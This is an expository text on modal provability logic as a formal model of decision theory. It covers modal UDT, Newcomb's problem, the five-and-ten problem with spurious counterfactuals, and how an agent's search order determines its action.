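Some modal logics stay hard even without variables. *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (2025) lists several whose variable-free fragments are PSPACE-complete, including the basic modal logic K. The closed part of GL is easy despite its size. As *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) notes, it contains infinitely many formulas of which no two are equivalent. The formulas □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on are an example.

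The advantage disappears if one adds further kinds of provability. Pakhomov proved that deciding even closed formulas is PSPACE-complete in Japaridze's logic GLP, which has an infinite sequence of provability operators of increasing strength where GL has one. Agents that search for proofs in PA+n don't need such a sequence, because PA+n proves φ exactly if PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. "PA+n proves φ" can therefore be written in GL as □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ), which adds only n + 1 boxes to the count.

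## Universes, agents, decision problems and decision theories as modal formulas

Each example so far had its own pair of equivalences, one for the agent and one for the world. Comparing agents across many worlds, or proving that no agent can do well in all of them, requires general definitions. Fallenstein defined universes, agents, decision problems and decision theories. Universes and agents are fully specified. A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe.

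### Lists in which exactly one formula is true

A *modal universe* is a list of closed formulas O₁, …, Oₖ such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true. Oᵢ stands for "the i-th possible outcome occurs". A *modal agent* is a list A₁, …, Aₘ that meets the same condition, where Aᵢ stands for "the agent takes its i-th action". For three formulas the condition is

GL ⊢ (A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ ¬A₃) ∨ (¬A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ ¬A₃) ∨ (¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ A₃).

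GL does not have to prove any of the formulas on the list. For example, (¬□⊥, □⊥) is a universe with two outcomes, because exactly one of the two formulas is true by propositional logic. In reality the first is true, but GL proves neither. In a table of levels, the condition means that every row contains exactly one "true" among the columns of the list. The "true" can change columns from one row to the next, as it does here after level 0, and the column where it eventually stays is the outcome that actually occurs.

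Slepnev's coding in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* was different. He allowed the action formulas to be true in any combination, so that two formulas described four actions. One of his examples is a world where the good outcome happens if the first formula is true and the second is false. Fallenstein's lists need one formula per action, but each formula then simply means that the agent takes that action. (The term "modal agent" is older than her definition. Barasz and colleagues used it for a player that receives its opponent as an argument, which is closer to a decision theory in Fallenstein's sense.)

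### How utility enters

A list of outcomes doesn't include preferences, so we add a ranking, which may contain ties. Outcomes that are equally good form a *preference level*. (Preference levels are unrelated to the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on of the truth tables.) If there are n preference levels, let Uᵢ be the formula "one of the outcomes on the i-th best preference level occurs". For example, if O₂, O₅ and O₇ are tied for best, U₁ is O₂ ∨ O₅ ∨ O₇. Since exactly one O is true, exactly one U is true, so U₁, …, Uₙ is also a modal universe. From here on, a universe is a list of this kind, with the best preference level first.

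The ranking keeps the order of the utilities but not their sizes, so prizes of 10, 5 and 0 yield the same three formulas as prizes of 1,000,000, 5 and 0. In a deterministic world, this loses nothing, because each action leads to one outcome and the best action is the one whose outcome ranks highest. Sizes matter when an action has several possible results. The usual standard, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. By this standard, a one-in-ten chance of 1,000,000 is better than a certain 5 and a one-in-ten chance of 10 is worse, even though the ranking of the prizes is the same in both cases.

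In a comment on Slepnev's post, Abram Demski pointed out that the outcome formulas could state expected values instead of prizes. U₁ might then mean "the expected utility is 7" and U₂ "the expected utility is 4". This works if the agent knows the exact probabilities, but expected values are often too hard to calculate, so he suggested that the agent look for provable lower bounds. He also considered a world drawn at random from all possible programs, where a finite list of formulas could not cover the infinitely many possible expected values.

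Even with expected values as outcomes, the agent has no degrees of belief about mathematics. It either can or can't prove that an action leads to an outcome, and it cannot treat an unproved statement as 90% likely. Barasz and colleagues listed replacing provability with probabilistic reasoning as an open problem. They expected this to be messier because probabilities permit mixed strategies, where a player randomises between actions, and mixed strategies introduce the complications of bargaining.

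### Decision problems

A *modal decision problem* with m actions and n preference levels is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true. Here a stands for the variables a₁, …, aₘ, one for each action, which may occur anywhere in the formulas. Substituting the formulas of an agent A for these variables gives a universe P(A).

Decision problems let us put different agents in the same situation, which we can't do with a universe alone. Given only the universe (⊤, ⊥), we can't tell whether the best outcome occurs because of what the agent does or would occur regardless.

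GL has to prove the "exactly one" condition for all values of the variables, including values that no agent could produce. Suppose that action 1 leads to the second-best of three outcomes, action 2 to the best and action 3 to the worst. The obvious list (a₂, a₁, a₃) is not a decision problem, because all three variables could be false. The following list is:

- P₁(a) = a₂
- P₂(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬a₂
- P₃(a) = ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂

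For a genuine agent, which takes exactly one action, the two lists are equivalent. Fallenstein considered imposing the condition only for genuine agents but guessed that it wasn't worth the trouble. Programs tend to satisfy the stricter condition anyway, because a final "else" covers the remaining cases.

A decision problem need not be fair. Two agents that take the same action can get different outcomes if the outcome also depends on what PA proves about them. Fallenstein defined the formal version of fairness, provable extensionality, as a separate property.

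### Decision theories

A *modal decision theory* is a list of modal formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u is short for the variables u₁, …, uₙ, one for each preference level. GL must again prove that exactly one formula in the list is true. The list must also be fully modalized, meaning that every occurrence of every variable lies inside a box.

The list (⊤, ⊥) is the decision theory that always takes action 1. The list (□u₁, ¬□u₁) takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise. The list (□u₁, □u₂) is not a decision theory, because both formulas are true at level 0 and both are false if PA proves neither outcome.

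A decision theory's variables stand for outcomes only, although the agents in the earlier examples searched for proofs of "if I take this action, this outcome occurs". In Fallenstein's first version, given in her comment on Slepnev's post, each formula Fᵢ(a, u) could mention both actions and outcomes, as long as they stayed inside boxes. The action variables are unnecessary because the fixed point theorem lets us solve the definitions aᵢ ↔ Fᵢ(a, u) for the actions, treating the outcomes as parameters, and the solution mentions only outcomes. In Barasz and colleagues' version of the theorem, a parameter that occurs only inside boxes in F also occurs only inside boxes in the solution, so the result is fully modalized.

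The agent a ↔ □(a → u₁) is an example. Its fixed point, calculated earlier, is □u₁, so (□u₁, ¬□u₁) is this agent written without self-reference. Slepnev's four cases are decision problems for this theory, with P₁(a) equal to ⊤, ⊥, a₁ and ¬a₁. For a genuine agent, every decision problem with two actions, two outcomes and no boxes in its formulas is equivalent to one of these four.

A decision theory takes a universe as input, and nothing in the universe marks which parts depend on the agent. Demski considered this an advantage, because the agent treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy of itself, without a special rule for copies.

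### The world runs the agent, and the agent reasons about the world

Only decision theories have to be modalized. A variable outside all boxes corresponds to a program that runs another program and uses the result, while a variable inside a box corresponds to a program that uses the halting oracle to check whether some statement about the other program has a proof. The universe may do both, but the agent may only check for proofs.

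Without this restriction, some pairs of agent and world would have no solution. Let T₁(u) be ¬u₁ and let P₁(a) be a₁, so that the agent takes action 1 exactly when the best outcome does not occur, and the best outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes action 1. Then A₁ would have to satisfy A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which no sentence does. If T₁(u) is ¬□u₁ instead, the condition becomes A₁ ↔ ¬□A₁, which has a solution.

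A solution exists as long as every route from the agent's action through the world and back to the agent's action passes through a box. The boxes could therefore go on the other side instead, so that the world depends only on what PA proves about the agent, while the agent may refer to outcomes directly. The mathematics would be the same. Fallenstein required boxes in the agent's formulas because the world is the larger program, which contains the agent and runs it.

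### One action list and one outcome list

Given a decision theory T and a decision problem P of matching size, we want an agent A and a universe U that satisfy

A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A),

where an equivalence between lists means that the formulas are equivalent one by one.

1. In each formula Tᵢ(u), substitute Pⱼ(a) for uⱼ, for every j. The result is Tᵢ(P(a)), and its only variables are a₁, …, aₘ.
2. Every uⱼ was inside a box, so everything that replaced it is inside a box too. The formulas Tᵢ(P(a)) are therefore modalized in all the action variables, even if P is not.
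3. By the fixed point theorem for several definitions, there are closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ such that GL ⊢ Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for each i.
4. Let Uⱼ be the formula Pⱼ(A). Then U ↔ P(A) holds trivially, and line 3 becomes A ↔ T(U).

These lists are an agent and a universe. GL proves that exactly one formula of T(u) is true whatever we substitute for u, so exactly one formula of T(U) is true, and hence exactly one formula of A is true. The same argument with P shows that exactly one formula of U is true.

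The pair is also unique up to provable equivalence. Suppose B and V are another solution, so that B ↔ T(V) and V ↔ P(B). We can replace V by P(B) even inside boxes, because GL proves them equivalent, which gives B ↔ T(P(B)). So B is a fixed point of the same definitions as A, and GL proves A ↔ B. Then U, which is P(A), is equivalent to P(B) and therefore to V.

So "the action that T takes on P" and "the outcome that T gets on P" have definite meanings for every such pair.

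### From programs to formulas

These definitions apply to a program if PA proves that the program's behaviour matches the formulas. The smallest example from earlier shows how this works. The world returns 10 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent is

```
def A():
    if provable("if A() == 1 then U() == 10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

Write [A()=1] for the arithmetic sentence that says that this program halts and returns 1. PA can trace the program line by line. The first line puts one question to the oracle, and by the arithmetical definition of a run, the answer is yes exactly if the quoted sentence has a proof. If the answer is yes, the program returns 1, and if it is no, the program returns 2. Hence

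PA ⊢ [A()=1] ↔ □([A()=1] → [U()=10])

PA ⊢ [A()=2] ↔ ¬[A()=1].

PA does not need to settle whether the quoted sentence has a proof in order to prove these two equivalences. They also show that A() always returns something, so PA can go on to trace the world program, which calls A() and then branches on the result:

PA ⊢ [U()=10] ↔ [A()=1]

PA ⊢ [U()=5] ↔ ¬[A()=1].

Now we can forget what the sentences in square brackets look like inside and treat them as variables.

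The same method works for any agent that asks the oracle a fixed, finite number of questions about actions and outcomes. With N questions, there are 2ᴺ possible sets of answers. For each set, we follow the rest of the code by hand and note which action it returns. The formula for action i is a disjunction with one part for each set of answers that leads to action i, and each part states which of the N sentences are provable and which are not. Every set of answers leads to exactly one action, so these formulas satisfy the "exactly one" condition. An agent that asks about each combination of two actions and two outcomes has 4 questions and 16 sets of answers. With three actions and four outcomes, there are 12 questions and 4,096 sets, but the structure of the code usually allows much shorter formulas.

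PA has to prove the equivalences, because formulas that merely share a truth value are not interchangeable inside boxes. For example, a world might query the oracle about whether PA proves 0 = 1, and return 10 if it does not and 5 if it does. This world returns 10, but the correct translation of [U()=10] is ¬□⊥, not ⊤. If an agent takes action 1 when PA proves U() = 10 and action 2 otherwise, its formula for action 1 is □¬□⊥. That formula is false, so the agent takes action 2. Translating [U()=10] as ⊤ would give □⊤, which is true, and we would wrongly predict action 1.

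Some programs have no translation. Barasz and colleagues mention the statement that PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω is the theory that combines all the theories PA+n. Consider a world that returns 10 exactly if this statement is true, and suppose that PA proved [U()=10] equivalent to some closed modal formula φ. Since PA+ω is consistent, φ would be true and would hold at all levels from some n on. Then PA+n would prove φ, and with it the consistency of PA+ω. But PA+ω includes PA+n, so it would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

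If a translation exists, the uniqueness of fixed points in arithmetic gives PA ⊢ [A()=i] ↔ Aᵢ, so we can find the program's action from a truth table.

### Newcomb's problem as a list of formulas

*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes the standard predictor as having "an excellent track record". Such a predictor could still be wrong this time, so four payoffs are possible. Let a₁ mean that the agent takes only the closed box, and let p mean that the predictor predicts this.

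| Payoff | Formula |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | p ∧ ¬a₁ |
| $1,000,000 | p ∧ a₁ |
| $1,000 | ¬p ∧ ¬a₁ |
| $0 | ¬p ∧ a₁ |

In Slepnev's program the predictor runs the agent, so p is the same sentence as a₁. The first and last formulas become a₁ ∧ ¬a₁ and ¬a₁ ∧ a₁, which are both equivalent to ⊥. The other two simplify to a₁ and ¬a₁. If we drop the impossible payoffs, Newcomb's problem is

P(a) = (a₁, ¬a₁),

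with $1,000,000 as the best outcome and $1,000 as the second-best. No agent can obtain $1,001,000, however it chooses. This derivation used only the code of the world, as did Slepnev's own proof of the two payoffs in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A predictor that runs its own reimplementation B() yields the same formulas, provided that PA proves [B()=1] ↔ [A()=1]. (If the predictor searched for a proof instead, p would be □a₁, which is not equivalent to a₁, and all four payoffs would stay on the list.)

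Three simple decision theories give the following results on this problem. One formula per theory is enough because T₂ is always ¬T₁ and U₁ is the same formula as A₁.

| T₁(u) | Definition of A₁ | Solution | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | A₁ ↔ ⊥ | ⊥ | both boxes | $1,000 |
| □u₁ | A₁ ↔ □A₁ | ⊤ | closed box only | $1,000,000 |
| ¬□u₁ | A₁ ↔ ¬□A₁ | ¬□⊥ | closed box only | $1,000,000 |

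An agent using the theory ¬□u₁ takes only the closed box unless PA proves that it gets the million. Its definition is Gödel's sentence. The agent does get the million, but PA does not prove that it does.

### Why T(U) is not an ordinary function call

The universe U contains the agent's action, so U is not defined until we have chosen the decision theory T, even though the notation A ↔ T(U) suggests that T receives U and then computes an action. On Newcomb's problem, the three theories in the table give three different universes, (⊥, ⊤), (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥).

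Treating T(U) as a function call can give wrong answers. Suppose we apply the contrarian to the universe (⊤, ⊥), which results from the theory □u₁. The contrarian's formula for taking only the closed box becomes ¬□⊤, which is false, so it seems to take both boxes in a universe that pays a million. The decision problem rules out that combination, and the contrarian in fact takes only the closed box. The error is pairing one theory with another theory's universe, much like changing the agent's action in the world's code without changing the predictor's copy. To compare two decision theories, we have to hold P fixed and solve for A and U separately for each.

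A decision theory's action depends on what PA proves about the universe, including the agent inside it, rather than on which outcome occurs. For example, the universes (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both pay the million in reality, but □u₁ is true only in the first, because PA proves ⊤ and does not prove ¬□⊥. A list that assigns an action to each outcome therefore cannot describe a decision theory.

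## Modal UDT: choosing by proof

The decision theories tried on Newcomb's problem so far were each built around at most one statement about the outcome. An agent meant for many different worlds has to compare all its actions and all the outcomes they might lead to. Modal UDT does this with the two nested loops of the Haskell program. Written as a program with a halting oracle behind `provable`, it looks like this:

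```
def A():
    for j in outcomes:        # from best to worst
        for i in actions:     # in a fixed order
            if provable("if A() == i then U() == j"):
                return i
    return default
```

If the search stops at outcome j and action i, the agent takes action i and gets outcome j, because PA proves only true sentences. The agent has already checked every better outcome and found no action that PA proves would lead to one. Fallenstein, in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* (2015), justifies searching from best to worst on the grounds that the agent gets the best outcome it can prove it can get.

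### The search as a list of formulas

Number the outcomes from best to worst and the actions in the order in which the agent tries them. The agent takes action i because of outcome j if □(aᵢ → uⱼ) is true and the corresponding formula is false for every earlier pair. The formula for action i is therefore a disjunction with one part for each outcome:

aᵢ ↔ "for some j, □(aᵢ → uⱼ) is true and no earlier pair is provable".

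The formula for the default action has one further part, which states that no pair at all is provable. With two actions, two outcomes and action 2 as the default, the formula for action 1 is

a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → u₁) ∨ [¬□(a₁ → u₁) ∧ ¬□(a₂ → u₁) ∧ □(a₁ → u₂)].

Exactly one of the action formulas is true, whatever the truth values of the boxes. If no pair is provable, only the default action's formula is true. Otherwise there is a first provable pair, and only the formula for its action is true. This argument uses only propositional logic, so GL proves its conclusion. Defining the formulas by the first provable pair also keeps them short. With three actions and four outcomes, there are 12 possible first pairs and one case in which no pair is provable, so the formulas need to cover 13 cases instead of 4,096 sets of oracle answers.

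The action variables on the right-hand side all lie inside boxes, so we can eliminate them as before. This leaves a decision theory stated only in terms of outcomes. For an agent that searches for proofs in PA plus an axiom φ, we replace □ with □φ throughout.

### Collecting the proofs first

Slepnev's original agent, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, first collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", rather than searching in order of preference. It then returns the action from the sentence with the best outcome, breaking ties in favour of the earliest action. If the collection is empty, it returns an arbitrary action.

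He worked out the formula for an agent that either acts (a) or doesn't, in a world where a good outcome (o) either happens or doesn't:

a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ [□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)].

This is the formula for a₁ above in different notation, except that the bracket lacks ¬□(a → o). Leaving it out makes no difference, because whenever □(a → o) is true, the first part makes the whole formula true.

The two versions agree for any number of actions and outcomes. The oracle's answers don't depend on when the agent asks, so the best pair in the full collection is also the first provable pair that the best-first search reaches. PA can verify this, so the two definitions are provably equivalent and have the same fixed points.

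Modal UDT goes through statements in order of preference and uses the oracle to check whether each has a proof of any length. An agent that instead listed proofs one by one and acted on the first relevant theorem might find a misleading conditional before a useful one, a danger that Slepnev pointed out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

The agent in that 2011 post also had to find a provable utility for every action. If it couldn't, its instructions were to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Modal UDT can act on a single provable conditional, and it takes its default action if there are none.

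### Newcomb's problem in both orders

When the predictor runs the agent, Newcomb's problem is P(a) = (a₁, ¬a₁), where a₁ means taking only the closed box. The conditional a₁ → u₁ is then a₁ → a₁, which PA proves. The agent's search therefore ends before it considers any outcome worse than the million, and since PA is sound, the agent gets the million. That requires taking only the closed box, so modal UDT does so whichever action it tries first.

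The order does affect what PA can prove about the agent. If the agent tries the closed box first, its first test succeeds at every level and A₁ = ⊤. If it tries both boxes first, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | □(a₂ → u₁) | □(a₁ → u₁) | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 1 | false | true | closed box only | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | false | true | closed box only | $1,000,000 |

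At level 0 the agent takes both boxes because "if I take both boxes, I get the million" counts as provable there. The conditional is false at level 0, so it does not count as provable at level 1 or above, and the agent takes only the closed box at those levels. The solution is A₁ = ¬□⊥, the same as for the theory ¬□u₁, so PA does not prove that the agent gets the million.

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, solves the same problem with a longer list. His agent first asks whether it can get the contents of both boxes, $1,001,000 in all, by taking only the closed box, and then whether it can get them by taking both. Only after that does it ask about the million. No agent can get $1,001,000, so "if I take only the closed box, I get $1,001,000" is equivalent to "I don't take only the closed box". The first test is therefore □¬a₁, and success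 leads to the closed box. The second is □a₁, and success leads to both boxes. The third test, a₁ → a₁ in a box, always succeeds and leads to the closed box. Altogether,

a₁ ↔ □¬a₁ ∨ ¬□a₁.

This is the definition p ↔ (□p → □¬p) that Fitting used as an example, and its solution is □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. According to the slides, it is easy to prove that the agent takes only the closed box. That is right for someone who trusts PA, but neither PA nor PA+1 proves it. PA+2 is the weakest of the theories PA+n that does.

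| Best payoff on the list | Action tried first | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | closed box only | closed | closed | closed | ⊤ |
| $1,000,000 | both boxes | both | closed | closed | ¬□⊥ |
| $1,001,000 | closed box only | closed | both | closed | □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ |
| $1,001,000 | both boxes | both | closed | closed | ¬□⊥ |

All four agents take only the closed box in reality. Listing an impossible payoff does no harm here, though it can make the agent settle at a later level.

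### Why level 0 matters

Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so the agent's first test succeeds there whatever world it is in. The agent therefore takes the first action in its order, and the world's formulas assign that action some outcome.

At level 1, a conditional counts as provable if it held at level 0. If the first action led to the best outcome at level 0, the first test succeeds again and the agent repeats the action. Otherwise, the first test fails at level 1 and all higher levels, because a boxed formula that has become false stays false. The agent then tests whether the conditional "if I take the second action, I get the best outcome" is provable. This conditional was vacuously true at level 0, because the agent did not take the second action there, so the test succeeds and the agent takes the second action at level 1.

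If the world's formulas contain no boxes, each action has the same outcome at every level. The agent takes its first action at level 0, its second at level 1 and so on, until one produces the best outcome on the list. It then takes that action at every later level, because the conditional "if the agent takes this action, the best outcome occurs" is true at every level.

Suppose none of the m actions produces the best outcome on the list. By level m the agent has taken each action exactly once, so the conditional "action i leads to outcome j" has held at all lower levels only if j is the actual outcome of action i. The search therefore finds the best outcome that some action achieves, and the agent takes the first action that achieves it. This choice stays the same at all later levels. So modal UDT, using only PA, gets the best achievable outcome in every world whose formulas contain no boxes.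 Slepnev had called it obvious that his agent gives the right answer whenever each action provably implies an outcome, and the argument above shows how this happens in worlds without boxes.

The trials are less reliable when the world's formulas contain boxes. An action may then have one outcome at level 0 and another in reality, so the agent can reject the action because of an outcome that the action doesn't actually have.

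### A reward for the consistency of PA

Let action 1 lead to the better of two outcomes if PA is consistent, and let action 2 lead to it otherwise:

- P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ □⊥)
- P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a)

PA is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, one might expect the agent to prove nothing about either action and fall back on its default. But the default plays no part. For an agent that tries action 1 first, the levels are:

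| Level | ¬□⊥ | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | worse |
| 1 | true | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | worse |
| 2 | true | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | better |
| 3 | true | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | worse |
| 4 | true | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | worse |

The agent takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome because PA proves a₂ → u₂ by the following argument. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first conditional on the agent's list, and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and then action 2 leads to the worse outcome. None of the three earlier conditionals is provable, so the agent acts on this one.

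An agent that tries action 2 first ends up taking action 1 and gets the better outcome. By the same reasoning, PA proves that if this agent takes action 1, then PA is consistent, which gives a₁ → u₁. Here the order of the actions determines whether the agent succeeds, although it looks like just a tie-breaking rule. It matters because it decides which action the agent takes at level 0, the only level at which PA counts as inconsistent.

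### When the agent needs its default

A small change to the problem brings the default into play. Let action 1 lead to the better outcome if PA+1 is consistent, and action 2 otherwise. The formula for the consistency of PA+1 is ¬□□⊥. If the agent again tries action 1 first, we get:

| Level | ¬□□⊥ | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | worse |
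| 1 | false | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | better |
| 2 | true | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | worse |
| 3 | true | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | better |
| 4 | true | none | default | depends on the default |

By level 4, each action has led to both outcomes at some lower level, so all four conditionals have failed. PA proves none of them, and the agent takes its default action at this level and all higher ones. If the default is action 1, the agent gets the better outcome, and if it is action 2, the worse. Nothing that PA proves about these conditionals favours one default over the other. (An agent that searches in PA+2, which has ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, proves a₁ → u₁ and takes action 1.)

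Without a default, all the action formulas would be false from level 4 on, and the list would not be an agent. The choice of default is otherwise free. Slepnev suggested making all action formulas false, which means not acting when there is only one formula. Fallenstein used action 1 in her formulas, and the Haskell program lets the user specify any action.

### Lower bounds instead of exact outcomes

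The default doesn't help an agent that can only prove something about a bad action. Suppose action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 5 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 0. PA proves neither "if I take action 1, I get exactly 10" nor "if I take action 1, I get exactly 5", but it does prove that action 2 yields 0. Even an agent that considers action 1 first therefore takes action 2 and gets 0, because the conditional about action 2 is the first provable one it finds.

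Demski's idea of searching for lower bounds, which he proposed for expected values too hard to calculate exactly, also solves this problem. The algorithm is otherwise unchanged, but each test now checks whether an action yields *at least* a given amount. PA easily proves that action 1 yields at least 5, so the agent stops at that test or earlier. It is therefore sure to get at least 5, which only action 1 can provide, and it actually gets 10.

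For a world drawn at random from all possible programs, Demski suggested that the agent spend a limited time searching for proofs and then take the action with the highest proved lower bound on expected utility. This gives up the exact calculation by levels. He regarded the lower bounds as a simple first idea because they do not use methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

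### How updateless is modal UDT?

Modal UDT keeps UDT's treatment of copies and predictions, but its agent observes nothing, so it has nothing to update on. It also uses no probabilities. The entry on *updateless decision theory* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes an optimal agent whose policy is the best one across a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. The modal UDT agent faces a single deterministic world whose program it knows completely.

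Some problems with observations and chance still fit this form if we treat a whole policy as one action. Slepnev does this for a version of the absent-minded driver problem, adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). To get home, a driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but he can't remember which one he is at. At each intersection he sees the result of a coin flip, and his choice can depend on it.

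The driver has four possible policies, since he can continue or exit on heads and likewise on tails. The two flips have four equally likely results. If he always continues or always exits, he never gets home. If he continues on heads and exits on tails, he gets home only when the flips are heads and then tails, which is one case in four. The opposite policy works only for tails and then heads, also one case in four.

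The agent first looks for a policy that provably gets the driver home in all four cases, then in three, then in two, then in one. Suppose it tries the policies in the order continue-continue, continue-exit, exit-continue, exit-exit, where the first word is for heads and the second for tails. It then chooses each policy in turn at levels 0 to 3, and from level 4 on it continues on heads and exits on tails. This gets the driver home in one of the four cases, which is the best possible result. Even a driver who could continue with any probability p would get home with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter.

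So the agent can handle observations and known probabilities, but someone has to write them into the decision problem beforehand. The list of actions also grows quickly with the number of observations. Two possible responses to each of 20 observations give 2²⁰ policies (more than a million), and each needs its own formula.

LaVictoire objected to the name "modal UDT" for a different reason. In 2015 he studied worlds where the outcome depends on whether PA proves that the agent takes a certain action, and he found that modal UDT does not always act in these worlds as people would intuitively expect an updateless agent to act. He acknowledged, however, that the name was already catching on.

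## Conditionals about actions the agent does not take

Modal UDT compares actions by the conditionals that PA proves about them, but it takes only one action. If PA can prove that the agent does not take an action, it also proves every conditional of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff", whatever the payoff. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that such spurious counterfactuals are a problem for UDT. The usual illustration is a choice that anyone would find easy.

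### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and receives the value of the bill it takes. Here a₅ and a₁₀ stand for the two actions, and u₀, u₅ and u₁₀ stand for payoffs of 0, 5 and 10. The agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action whose provable payoff is higher. PA easily proves a₅ → u₅ and a₁₀ → u₁₀ from the world's code, so the agent should take the ten-dollar bill.

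*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the agent can end up with the five instead. The two lines marked ★ depend on special knowledge about the agent.

1. PA ⊢ a₅ → u₅, from the code of the world.
2. PA ⊢ □(a₅ → u₅), because PA can check its own proof of line 1.
3. ★ PA ⊢ "the agent finds the proof of a₅ → u₅ and stores 5 for the five".
4. PA ⊢ □a₅ → □¬a₁₀, because the agent takes only one bill.
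5. PA ⊢ □a₅ → □(a₁₀ → u₀), because a false statement implies anything.
6. ★ PA ⊢ □a₅ → "the agent finds the proof of a₁₀ → u₀ and stores 0 for the ten".
7. PA ⊢ □a₅ → a₅, because an agent that has stored 5 for the five and 0 for the ten takes the five.
8. PA ⊢ a₅, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent takes the five. The agent believes that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. This is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent acts on that belief and does not take the ten.

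Lines 3 and 6 go from "there is a proof" to "this is the proof the agent acts on". If PA proves a₅, then it proves both a₁₀ → u₁₀ and a₁₀ → u₀. So line 6 requires the agent to look for the payoff 0 before the payoff 10 when it considers the ten, and PA must be able to verify this from the agent's program. Line 3 similarly requires the agent to look for 5 first when it considers the five. These steps cannot be available for every agent, because one could then exchange the two bills throughout the derivation and prove a₁₀ too, which would make PA inconsistent.

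Another version of the agent seems biased towards the ten. In *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five yields x and the ten yields y, with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0". If P is provable, a long enough search finds the proof and the agent takes the five, which makes both halves of P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent takes the five. Searching longer doesn't correct the mistake, because a long search finds the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by requiring a proof only for taking the five.

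Slepnev's 2012 example illustrates the same point with an outside adviser who gives the agent a proof. The agent checks that the proof is valid, then takes the action it shows to be best. An adviser who supplies a spurious but valid proof instead of a genuine one can lead the agent to take a bad action.

### What the agent looks for first

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the search order determines the action. His agent has a halting oracle and a separate ordered list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list and stores the first payoff that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and PA proves the true payoff of each action.

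An action's *first guess* is the first payoff on its list. The agent always stores either the first guess or the true payoff. Suppose that PA proves a wrong payoff for some action. PA also proves the true one, and the action cannot have both payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every payoff on the list, so the agent stops at the first.

So the agent's choice depends on just two numbers per action. Say that action X *dominates* action Y if X's first guess and X's true payoff are both higher than Y's first guess, where a tie counts in favour of the action with the higher number. PA proves that the agent never takes a dominated action:

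- Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take Y. The agent then stores Y's first guess.
- For X, it stores either the first guess or the true payoff, and both beat Y's first guess.
- So the agent doesn't take Y. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves outright that the agent doesn't take Y.

Benson-Tilsen calls an action *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it (with ties broken as before). He proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. Equivalently, the agent takes the best of the actions that no other action dominates.

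In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first guess is 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. The guess and the true payoff for the five are both 5, which is higher than the guess of 0 for the ten, so the five dominates the ten. The five is safe, and the agent takes it. Suppose instead that the first guess for both bills is 10, the highest payoff. The true payoff for the five is not higher than the guess of 10 for the ten, so the five no longer dominates the ten, and the agent takes the ten.

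The table shows the agent's payoff with four different searches, first when action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, and then with those values swapped. The possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favor of action 2.

| First guess for action 1 | First guess for action 2 | Agent gets, if the actions pay 5 and 10 | Agent gets, if they pay 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
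| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the agent happens to begin its search with the true payoffs of the first world and does well there. The same search fails when the payoffs are swapped.

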